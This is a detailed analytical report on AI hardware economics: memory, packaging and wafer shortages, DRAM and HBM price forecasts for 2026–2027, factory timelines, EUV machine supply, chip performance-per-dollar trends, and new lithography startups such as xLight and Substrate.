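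If a site has no spare power, even a chip that earns money may be worth replacing, depending on rental prices. Including its share of the server's power, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts and a B200 about 1.8. At rents of $2.74 and $6.62 an hour, the H100 earns $1.96 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and the B200 earns $3.68. A new server costs about $0.58 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, so the owner would gain more than a dollar per kilowatt-hour by replacing the H100, after paying for the server. At April's B200 rent of $3.68 an hour, replacement would add only 8 cents of revenue per kilowatt-hour, which is less than the server costs, so the owner would do better to keep the H100.

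The figure of $13 billion a year assumes the equipment is worthless after three years. A developer that uses its chips for frontier training for three years and then for inference can charge less than that to training. If inference customers still pay well for older chips in 2029 or 2030, the yearly cost of chips bought today will be closer to the five-year or seven-year figure. If new chips become plentiful before then, the old ones will lose value faster. Developers that bought at 2026 prices will bear that loss, and those that buy later will train more cheaply.

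## Memory, packaging and wafer shortages, and when new factories could end them

### How an AI chip is put together

An AI chip combines a processor, several stacks of memory and a package that joins them. TSMC makes nearly all the processors and does most of the packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory.

A processor begins as part of a wafer, a polished silicon disc 30 centimeters across. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, develops the coating to remove part of it, and etches away the material this uncovers. It repeats this cycle with different masks, along with hundreds of other steps, to build the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks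 to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, says a 3-nanometer wafer takes about 70 masks. ("3-nanometer" is the name of a manufacturing generation and no longer measures anything on the chip.) About 20 of the masks need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines for volume production. Once the wiring is finished, a saw cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies, and the ones that work become processors.

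The memory makers work in a similar way, but their wafers hold DRAM, the working memory in every computer and phone. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), they stack a dozen or so thin DRAM dies and connect them with wires that run vertically through the silicon. A stack of the newest type, HBM4, moves about 2.5 terabytes of data a second. Ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of the processor's edge moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, by Patel's figures, which would leave the processor idle most of the time.

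In packaging, TSMC places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin, very densely wired layer of silicon. It calls this method CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. The finished chip then goes through tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

Each chip needs all the parts, so the scarcest one sets the output:

chips = the smallest of (processors, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packages)

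If suppliers can deliver processors for 100,000 chips a month, memory for 80,000 and packaging for 95,000, Nvidia gets only 80,000 chips. More memory could raise that to 95,000, where packaging becomes the limit, but more packaging alone would add nothing. So a shortage can end in one part of the supply chain without making chips easier to buy.

Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, estimates that making a gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 of DRAM.

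### How much of a chip's cost is memory

Epoch AI has estimated what the four largest American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) spend on each chip component. It worked out a parts list for every chip from financial disclosures, supplier filings and analysts' reports, then multiplied the costs by the number of chips made each quarter.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
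|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Processor dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Each range shows how a component's share changes when its own cost is very low or very high and the other costs stay at their middle values. If memory's cost is at one extreme and all other costs are at the opposite extreme, memory's share ranges from 42% to 62% in early 2024 and from 54% to 73% in late 2025. These wider ranges overlap, but memory's share probably did rise, because an error in the memory price would tend to push both figures in the same direction.

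Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. The designers bought more chips and put more memory in each. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice the H200's 141.

The estimates cover only the chip itself and, as Epoch AI notes, exclude the ordinary DRAM elsewhere in the server. They also stop at the end of 2025, before most of the price increases described below. If HBM prices rose by 121%, as in one forecast for 2027, and the prices of the other components rose by 15%, memory would make up about three quarters of component costs.

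### From packaging to memory, and perhaps to wafers

The first serious shortage was in packaging. In late 2024 and early 2025 the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC added capacity during 2025, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%.

By then HBM was running short. The four designers used nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025, as production moved to chips with more memory. American export controls had also cut off Chinese buyers, who took about 7 million stacks from Samsung in December 2024 alone. Their exit raised the designers' share of the supply, but by itself it would have made memory easier to get, so the shortage must have come from the designers' own growth. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold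 a year.

The memory makers were badly prepared for this. They lost money in 2023 and, according to Patel, built no new factories for three or four years. HBM also takes far more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecasts that HBM will use 22% of the three companies' DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of the DRAM industry's output in bits. A wafer of HBM therefore yields roughly a third as much memory as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte added to an AI chip takes about three away from phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

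Processor wafers were easier to get, because AI was a small part of the market. The four designers used about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid makers of phones and PCs when they needed more. Wafers are becoming harder to get as AI chips move to the 3-nanometer process. TSMC had raised its 3-nanometer output to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 and still couldn't meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for 35 to 38 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year if nobody else used any. But TSMC also makes ordinary processors for Apple, AMD and Amazon on these lines, and Patel says it prefers to serve that steadier business first. When Google asked for more wafers after demand for its Gemini models jumped in late 2025, TSMC could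 offer it perhaps 5–10% more for 2026.

Packaging is also in short supply again. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from October 2026, reports that packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive. By late 2026, memory, packaging and wafers were all scarce, and memory was the scarcest.

### Prices at the end of 2026

Makers sell ordinary DRAM on contracts whose prices usually change every quarter. Those prices rose by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026. Together, these increases would nearly triple the price in six months. The rises have since slowed. TrendForce expects 10–15% for the last quarter of 2026 and 3–8% for the first quarter of 2027, according to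 CFi.CN's *HBM爆发驱动存储涨价 DRAM紧缺延续至2027年* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from December 2. Samsung is reportedly asking for a larger fourth-quarter increase of around 20%, its fourth quarterly increase in a row, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026).

Almost all growth in DRAM revenue now comes from higher prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing the research firm Counterpoint, reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose about 4%. Revenue per unit of memory was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier.

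HBM prices have lagged behind because buyers and makers set them once a year. By early 2026 makers were earning less from a wafer of HBM than from a wafer of ordinary server memory, so they had good reason to demand much higher prices for 2027. In August, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) relayed forecasts of an increase of more than 50%, including one of 79% from the bank UBS. By October the Korea Economic Daily was predicting 121%, according to Hart's *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (2026). That would raise the price of a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4 from $600 to about $1,300.

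The higher figure is plausible. If ordinary memory sells for $10 per gigabyte and an HBM wafer yields a third as many gigabytes, a maker has to charge about $30 per gigabyte of HBM, or $1,080 per stack, to earn the same from each wafer. The extra cost of stacking would push that price higher. HBM is unlikely to become cheap while ordinary DRAM stays expensive. SK Hynix said on October 28 that it had settled 2027 HBM prices and volumes with its main customers, but it didn't disclose the prices (박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). Its operating profit for the quarter was 80% of its revenue.

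TSMC is raising prices too, though by much less. TechNode's June report forecast that 3-nanometer wafers would become 15% more expensive in the second half of 2026. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports a further increase of 5–10% on advanced processes in 2027, plus 10–15% on capacity that makers of AI and other high-performance chips order beyond their original plans. Some customers may also have to pay in advance, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). TSMC is reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, but it hasn't confirmed this.

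The effect on a data center's costs depends on how much each component contributes to them. If all of TSMC's reported increases took full effect, a chip that costs $6,400 to make, like Nvidia's B200, would cost about $560 more. This estimate uses Epoch AI's breakdown of chip costs for late 2025. The increase is 1.4% of the $39,000 per chip spent on servers in the modeled one-gigawatt data center, and 0.9% of the data center's yearly bill.

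Memory matters far more. A chip with 288 gigabytes needs eight stacks of 36 gigabytes, so an extra $700 per stack adds $5,600. That is 14% of the server price and about 9% of the yearly bill, which is more than free electricity would save the data center. Nvidia reportedly plans to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027, so it seems to be passing the increase on to buyers.

Chip designers and cloud companies are trying to use less memory. Nvidia is considering versions of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with shorter or older HBM stacks than it had planned. Some server buyers have switched from memory modules of 96 or 128 gigabytes to modules of 32 or 64, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). These changes lower the price of a server, but a chip with less memory may do less useful work.

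### How long a new factory takes

A chip factory needs a site with a great deal of power and water. The company builds a clean room there, a hall whose ventilation replaces all the air about every three seconds to remove dust. Patel estimates that construction takes two to three years, compared with less than a year for the fastest data centers. The company can install the machines only after construction, and several of them have long waiting lists.

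Few of the dies on the first wafers work, and engineers spend months adjusting the process until the yield, the share of working dies, is high enough to make a profit. HBM buyers also test each new product before accepting it, which can take longer than planned. Samsung announced a 12-layer version of HBM3E, the previous generation, in February 2024, but reportedly didn't pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025. Even after that, Epoch AI allows about 8 weeks between the use of HBM in packaging and the sale of the finished chip, and 12 weeks for a processor wafer.

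Because the memory makers began building only after prices had risen, Patel expects no meaningful new factories before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, the companies have to add production in existing buildings. SK Hynix is filling its M15X plant in Cheongju and expects its DRAM shipments to grow by around 25% in the last quarter of 2026 alone. Micron bought a factory in Taiwan from a maker of older types of chips.

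The main expansions are below. Except for M15X, the dates are targets that the companies gave in late 2025 and early 2026.

| Plant | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, South Korea | HBM | full capacity by end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first factory, South Korea | DRAM and HBM | clean room opens in first half of 2027 |
| Micron Idaho, first factory | DRAM | first wafers in mid-2027 |
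| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan (bought from Powerchip) | DRAM | second half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, second factory | 3-nanometer logic | second half of 2027 |
| Samsung P5, South Korea | DRAM and HBM | 2028 |
| Micron Idaho, second factory | DRAM | end of 2028 |
| Micron New York | DRAM | 2030 or later |

A factory usually reaches full output several quarters after its target date for first wafers. If the companies keep to these dates, supply will improve slightly in 2027 and substantially in 2028 and 2029. A new memory factory making 100,000 wafers a month could supply about 7 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year, and a 3-nanometer factory making 30,000 wafers a month could supply about 6.5 gigawatts.

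TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM output, in bits, to rise from 9% at the end of 2026 to 13% a year later. If total DRAM output grew by 20%, HBM output would grow by about 73%. That would be fast for a factory business but far below the recent growth in demand from AI chips. TrendForce expects the supply of ordinary server memory modules to grow by only 15–20% in 2027.

Once the buildings are ready, the supply of ASML's EUV machines may become the limit. A gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 2 million EUV passes, counting both logic and memory. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year, so producing a gigawatt of systems a year takes about three and a half machines. ASML makes about 70 machines a year, and Patel thinks it can reach only a little over 100 by 2030 because its suppliers of mirrors and light sources can't expand quickly.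 He expects about 700 machines to be in use by then, which could support 200 gigawatts a year if they worked only on AI. That is ample for a single company, but capacity is tight across the industry because it also supplies phones, PCs and cars.

ASML's machines are cheap relative to the data centers that depend on them. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of data center capacity they supply costs $38 billion in Epoch AI's model and about $50 billion in Patel's estimate. Buyers can easily afford more machines, and some have reportedly offered to buy them for SK Hynix, but ASML still has to build them.

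### What halving memory prices would save

HBM makes up about half of the $6,400 it costs to produce a B200. That $3,200 is 8% of the server price per chip. Servers account for 60% of the yearly bill, so halving the price of HBM would cut the bill by about 2.5% (0.08 × 0.60 × 0.50).

That excludes ordinary memory. Nvidia's GB200 servers have about 240 gigabytes of it per GPU, in a low-power form called LPDDR5. SemiAnalysis forecast that spot prices for this type would rise above $10 per gigabyte in 2026, according to Digital Today. At $10, it would add $2,400 per GPU. The memory for a chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM would then cost $12,800 in total, at the HBM prices predicted for 2027.

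| Memory counted | Share of server price | Saving on the yearly bill if its price halves |
|---|---|---|
| HBM in a B200 | 8% | 2.5% |
| The same, plus ordinary memory at $10 per gigabyte | 14% | 4% |
| 288 GB of HBM at the predicted 2027 price, plus ordinary memory | 28% | 9% |

The last row shows the largest saving but is the least useful, because the bill starts about 11% higher. Halving a price of $1,300 per stack lowers it to $650, slightly more than a stack cost in 2026. A developer would save 9% compared with 2027 and almost nothing compared with 2026.

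Each row assumes that chip designers pass the saving on dollar for dollar. If Nvidia instead kept its gross margin at 75% of the selling price, every dollar off its costs would take four dollars off the price, and the 2.5% in the first row would become 10%. SemiAnalysis estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024. That share is much higher than those above, partly because it includes ordinary servers and, as Patel explains, some of Nvidia's markup on the memory it resells. Taken at face value, the estimate implies a saving of about 13% from halving memory prices, which is best read as an upper limit.

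More memory could also lower costs by bringing down rents, because memory is the scarcest part and each additional stack lets Nvidia or Google finish more chips. A B200 rented for $6.62 an hour in early December, while the modeled data center's full cost per chip-hour is $1.78. Closing a quarter of that gap would save a renter 18%, twice the saving in the table's best case.

### Whether memory prices could crash

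Memory shortages have repeatedly ended in gluts. When prices are high, every maker decides to expand, and the new factories open together two or three years later. One company's DRAM is much like another's, so buyers switch to whoever is cheapest. Makers have spent most of a factory's cost by the time it opens, so they keep producing even at prices that don't cover their investment.

In each of the last two downturns, the contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DRAM chip fell by about two thirds within roughly two years. It dropped from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.81 at the end of 2019, after cloud companies had bought more than they needed. It recovered to $4.10 in 2021, when people were buying computers during the pandemic, and then fell to $1.30 by September 2023. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won that year. Earlier gluts bankrupted the German maker Qimonda in 2009 and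 Japan's Elpida in 2012, which is partly why only three large companies remain.

Memory prices have more room to fall than ever before. SK Hynix has an operating margin of 80%, so it could cut its prices by two thirds and still have a margin of about 40%. Earlier crashes also followed simultaneous factory expansions like the one planned for 2027 and 2028.

Some early signs of a turn have appeared. According to TrendForce, cloud companies built up stocks of server memory in the spring of 2026 because they couldn't get enough processors to go with it, and they have kept buying because they expect a shortage in 2027. This kind of stockpiling makes demand look larger than it is, and when it stops, orders can fall much faster than use. In flash storage, the other main kind of memory chip, data center customers are already cutting orders, and TrendForce thinks prices may dip in early 2027. Investors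 also seem to expect a peak. Analysts cited by CFi.CN argue that the low valuations of SK Hynix and Micron already reflect one.

There are good reasons to expect a milder or later fall this time. AI agents need more ordinary processors per GPU, each with its own memory. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes a shift from one processor for every four GPUs toward one for every GPU. High prices have also pushed other buyers out of the market. Patel's firm expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. If memory became cheaper, some of those customers would return and buy part of the surplus.

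The biggest change from earlier cycles is in the contracts. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that AI and cloud companies are signing for three to five years. SK Hynix alone has agreements with 14 customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Most run for five years, and the price follows the market within an agreed range, according to *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권, 2026). Customers also pay deposits that they presumably lose if they don't buy. In July, Nvidia and SK Hynix's parent group announced a partnership worth more than $500 billion that includes future memory supply, but they have signed only letters of intent, according to *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM* (Chen, 2026).

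These agreements limit price movements in both directions. TrendForce already finds that they restrain increases for the customers who signed them and shift the increases to everyone else. In a glut, they would limit how far prices fall for those same customers. Suppose contracts cover 60% of output and let prices fall by at most 30%, while prices in the rest of the market fall by two thirds. The average price would then drop by 45%, but the large AI companies, which hold most of the contracts, would see a drop of only 30%. The actual ranges are secret, so the true figures could be quite different.

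Buyers don't always honor long contracts when prices crash. During the polysilicon shortage of the 2000s, solar companies signed contracts of up to ten years and paid deposits. When the price collapsed in 2011, many stopped buying. One supplier, Hemlock, sued the German company SolarWorld and won almost $800 million in 2016, but SolarWorld became insolvent the next year. Memory makers now have much richer customers, such as Microsoft and Google, that can afford to honor their contracts. It is less clear whether the AI startups could do so after a slump. Contracts may even make an eventual glut worse, since a maker with guaranteed sales is more willing to build factories.

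A memory glut is unlikely before 2028, when several of the new factories should be producing in volume, and it would probably also require a slowdown in AI spending. If the price of all memory then fell by two thirds from its predicted 2027 level, the yearly bill for the data center with 288-gigabyte chips would fall by about 12%. That would still be only about 2% below the original $8.5 billion, though each chip would have 50% more HBM.

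If memory prices crashed, cheap memory in 2029 would mainly help developers that were buying new servers that year or renting from someone who was. Developers that had installed servers at 2027 prices would benefit little, because those prices would stay in their yearly costs until about 2032.

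## New chip designs and manufacturing methods

### The trend a breakthrough has to beat

The computation that a dollar of AI hardware buys has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI. Computation per watt has doubled about every 2.7 years. A new technology will therefore lower the cost of training only if it beats the conventional chips on sale when it is ready.

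A newer estimate of the trend is higher. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* adds up the peak speed of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers spent on them. By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as Blackwell chips arrived. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and their cost 3.5-fold, so each year a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training, which is between the two estimates.

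Even the slower trend matters more than cheap electricity or cheap memory. If server cost per FLOP halves every 2.5 years and the rest of a data center's cost, which depends mostly on power, halves every 2.7 years, a run of fixed size would cost 34% as much by the end of 2030 as it does now. A $490 million run like Grok 4's would then cost about $170 million. At that rate, a one-time saving of 20% equals ten months of progress, and the 9% that expensive memory could add to the cost in 2027 would set progress back about four months.

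### Smaller transistors, better designs and shorter numbers

Chip designers get these gains from more and better transistors, circuits suited to AI, and numbers stored in fewer bits. At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said a single Nvidia GPU had become roughly a thousand times faster over the previous decade. He credited shorter numbers with a factor of 16, more powerful instructions with 12.5, better transistors with 2.5, and skipping multiplications by zero with 2. Skipping zeros mostly speeds up running finished models and rarely helps training.

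The powerful instructions run on tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. An ordinary core fetches an instruction, reads a few numbers, does one calculation and stores the result. A tensor core multiplies whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. Dally estimates that handling the instruction used to take about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic, and that with tensor cores it takes about 22% as much energy as the arithmetic. Nvidia can't repeat a gain of that size, because so little overhead remains.

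Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has 80 billion transistors and its 2016 P100 has 15 billion, but the H100 cost six times as much, so buyers got slightly fewer transistors per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. Almost all of that gain must have come from better circuits and lower-precision number formats, although part of the price increase was Nvidia's growing margin.

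Shorter numbers help because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so the same chip can fit many more multipliers. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move faster between chips. As a rule of thumb, halving the length doubles the speed. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and now sometimes 4.

Number formats have very little room left to shrink. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. In the usual format, the positive ones are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Training changes each parameter by tiny amounts, and if a parameter of 1 should become 1.001, a 4-bit format rounds it back to 1 and the update is lost. Developers get around this by keeping a more precise copy of the parameters and using the short numbers only for the multiplications. They also give each small block of numbers its own scale factor. With these methods,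 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4 bits in 2025, and it was nearly as accurate as an 8-bit version.

A developer that still trains in 8 bits can therefore hope for one more doubling of arithmetic speed by moving to 4 bits. Below that, a 2-bit number has only four possible values and a 1-bit number has two. Some researchers have trained small models with numbers this short, but frontier developers are unlikely to be able to do the same without making their models larger to compensate.

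### Rubin, TPUs and Trainium against the trend

Epoch AI compares chips by peak speed per dollar, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000:

| Chip | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 |

The figure for the GB300 depends on its 4-bit speed. By Nvidia's specifications, it does 50% more 4-bit operations per second than the GB200 but no more 8-bit ones, and it costs more. At 8 bits it offers only about 1.6 times the H100's performance per dollar, less than the GB200. If the GB300 is counted at 8 bits, average performance per dollar grew about 31% a year instead of 40% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. The 31% rate is almost exactly the old one, so developers that haven't moved to 4-bit training have seen little of the recent acceleration.

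The table makes Google's and Amazon's chips look better than they would to an outside customer, because it uses what the two companies pay their suppliers, while Nvidia's prices include its margin. It also leaves out the rest of the server, the network and the building, which cost about the same whichever chip a developer uses. In the table, the TPU v6e has a more than threefold advantage over the GB200, but SemiAnalysis's estimates of hourly costs give the newer TPUv7 an advantage of only about 1.6-fold per operation.

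Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, is roughly on trend. Nvidia said at the January 2026 launch that training a large "mixture of experts" model, which uses only part of its parameters for each word, would take a quarter as many chips as with Blackwell. But Rubin chips draw more power. At roughly 200 kilowatts per rack of 72, a gigawatt supports about 360,000 of them, compared with 545,000 Blackwell chips. If each does the work of four Blackwell chips, a gigawatt of Rubin chips does 2.6 times as much work. It also costs more, about $50 billion by Patel's estimate, compared with $38 billion for Blackwell in Epoch AI's model. Work per dollar would therefore double about two years after Blackwell. The old trend predicts a 1.7-fold increase over two years, and the newer one predicts 2.2-fold.

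This estimate relies on Nvidia's own claim and on two cost figures from different researchers. If each Rubin chip did the work of three Blackwell chips instead of four, the gain would be 1.5-fold, below both trends. Much of the improvement is again in 4-bit arithmetic, where peak training speed rose 3.5-fold. Peak speed at 16 bits rose only about 1.6-fold, so a developer that needed 16-bit arithmetic would get less computing per dollar from Rubin than from Blackwell.

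Amazon advertises its Trainium3 servers, released in December 2025, as 4.4 times as fast as the previous ones. But they hold 144 chips instead of 64, so each chip is about twice as fast as a Trainium2. Amazon also says that, in the best case, customers have halved their training costs with its chips, compared with alternatives it doesn't name.

### What a cheaper wafer could save

New manufacturing methods would mostly make processor wafers cheaper, and wafers are a small part of a data center's cost. A wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process sells for about $19,500, so the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips cost $1.07 billion, or 2% of the data center's $50 billion cost. If wafers were free and every company in the chain passed on the saving, the developer would save 2%. If Nvidia instead kept its margin at 75% of the price, the developer would save almost 9%.

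While chips are scarce, making more wafers would save developers more than making each wafer more cheaply, because the extra supply could lower the price of renting chips. That would require the supply of memory and packaging to keep up.

### High-NA EUV machines

A lithography machine's finest detail follows from a short formula:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the machine's mirrors collect, and k depends on the process. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. With k at 0.3, a standard machine with an NA of 0.33 can print lines of about 12 nanometers, and ASML's new High-NA machines, with an NA of 0.55, can print lines of about 7 nanometers. A single High-NA exposure could be enough for very fine layers that now need two or three.

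Each High-NA exposure costs more, though. A High-NA machine costs around $380 million and a standard one around $235 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm class chipmaking with particle accelerators*. ASML rates the High-NA machine at 175 wafers an hour, compared with 220 for the standard machine. High-NA therefore costs about twice as much per unit of hourly capacity, so it saves money only on layers where it replaces at least two standard exposures.

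High-NA is the most advanced of the new methods. ASML (2026) reports that Intel has processed more than a million wafers with it across machine tests, research and volume production. In volume production, Intel uses it for selected layers of some laptop processors. Intel also plans to use it for its next process, 14A, with mass production in 2028.

High-NA EUV machines will take longer to reach AI processor production because they can print only half the usual area in one exposure. That is too small for the largest AI chips, so designers have to stitch two exposures together or divide the chip into smaller pieces. ASML's solution is a mask twice as large. TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) reports that ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, expects this to raise the machines' productivity by 40%, but production would start only in 2033, after a pilot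 line in 2031. TSMC plans to start using High-NA in volume in 2030.

Memory makers may benefit first. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use High-NA for DRAM in 2028. DRAM dies are small enough to fit within its limited exposure area, and memory makes up a much larger part of an AI chip's cost than the processor does. Neither company has announced how much it expects to save. EUV is only one of hundreds of steps in making DRAM, so High-NA will probably have little effect on HBM prices before 2030.

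### New light sources

The American startup xLight wants to replace the light source in ASML's lithography machines. ASML's source drops molten tin into a vacuum chamber 50,000 times a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a second turns it into plasma that emits EUV light (Optics & Photonics News, *FELs and the Future of Lithography*). In xLight's free-electron laser, a particle accelerator would send electrons past a row of magnets at nearly the speed of light. The magnets would bend the electrons' path back and forth, making them emit EUV light directly. One such laser would supply twenty or more lithography machines (van Gerven, 2025, *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*).

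A brighter light source lets a lithography machine process more wafers per hour. As features shrink, the light-sensitive coating needs more light to record them accurately, so a machine with the same source gets slower with each generation, according to the American Physical Society's *2024 Newsletter*. In *Building The World's Most Powerful Lasers*, xLight promises four times the power, half the cost of EUV and a 20% cut in the total cost of a wafer. That wafer saving would cut the cost of the modeled gigawatt by 0.4%, or 1.7% with Nvidia's markup.

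The 20% assumes that EUV makes up 40% of a wafer's cost, a figure from xLight's own analysis. A $235 million machine, financed over five years like a server, costs about $56 million a year, or $95 for each of its 590,000 yearly exposures. The 20 EUV exposures on a 3-nanometer wafer cost $1,900, a tenth of the wafer's selling price. Maintenance, masks and power add to that, and TSMC's own cost is well below its selling price, so EUV could be 40% of TSMC's cost, but 40% is too high as a share of what Nvidia pays.

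xLight hasn't yet produced EUV light for a chip factory. The American government signed a final award of $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York, in June 2026, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). The company plans to start using it there in 2028, on existing EUV machines.

By then, ASML may have improved its own tin-based source enough to make switching unattractive. xLight says the tin source can't physically meet future needs, but in February 2026 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt version that should eventually allow 400 to 500 wafers an hour (*ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026)). Michael Purvis, ASML's lead engineer for the source, told Reuters he saw a reasonably clear path to 1,500 watts, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* reports plans for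 50% faster machines by 2030. If ASML ships 100 machines that year, the extra speed would add as much capacity as another 50 machines. In September ASML chose to stay with tin over the accelerator approach, which Elon Musk has backed (*ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026)).

### X-ray lithography

Substrate, another American startup, wants to replace ASML's machines altogether. It uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays, whose shorter wavelength could allow fine features to be printed in one exposure. It also plans to run its own factories. Founder James Proud says the company could cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from $100,000 to about $10,000 by the end of the decade, with large-scale production from 2028 (TrendForce, 2025).

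Substrate forecasts that wafers made with conventional methods will cost $100,000. A $10,000 wafer would be about half today's price of $19,500, which would cut the modeled data center's cost by 1%, or 4% with Nvidia's markup. If wafers rose to $100,000, the data center would cost 9% more even without a markup, and Substrate's method would be worth much more.

Substrate says its prototype has printed a layer of contacts 12 nanometers across and connection holes spaced 30 nanometers center to center, according to Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises 100M to take on ASML and TSMC*. That is impressive for a startup, but a 3-nanometer chip needs about 70 masks, each aligned with the layers below to within a few nanometers, and a factory has to print thousands of wafers a day with very few defects. IBM installed an accelerator for X-ray lithography in New York State in 1991 and abandoned the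 method later that decade.

Substrate also has very little money for its ambitions, and it is very unlikely to reach production in 2028. It raised $100 million but expects one leading-edge factory to cost about $50 billion by 2030. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, noted that its valuation was about one two-thousandth of the combined value of ASML and TSMC.

### New makers of advanced chips

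More competition could also lower wafer prices, though the larger benefit would again be extra supply. TSMC's gross margin is well over half, so if rivals somehow forced it to sell at cost, wafer prices would fall by more than 50%, but the modeled data center would become only a little more than 1% cheaper.

| Company | Results so far | Volume target |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | laptop processors on its 18A process | 2028 for 14A |
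| Samsung | 2-nanometer phone chips; a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla | already producing; Texas factory to follow |
| Rapidus, Japan | working 2-nanometer test transistors in 2025 | 2027 |
| Terafab (Tesla and SpaceX) | no production yet | third quarter of 2028 |

Samsung and Intel are the most likely to take AI orders from TSMC before 2030 because they already have factories, engineers and customers. Rapidus started in 2022 with heavy government support and has never made chips in volume. Even if it meets its 2027 date for a first product, it may still take years to reach the yields that a large AI chip needs.

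Terafab has by far the biggest goal, a terawatt of computing chips a year. At 55,000 processor wafers per gigawatt, that would take 55 million wafers a year, more than 25 times TSMC's recent 3-nanometer output. Making the processors and memory would take about 3,500 EUV machines, five times as many as Patel expects to exist in 2030, so ASML can't build enough machines for anything close to a terawatt this decade.

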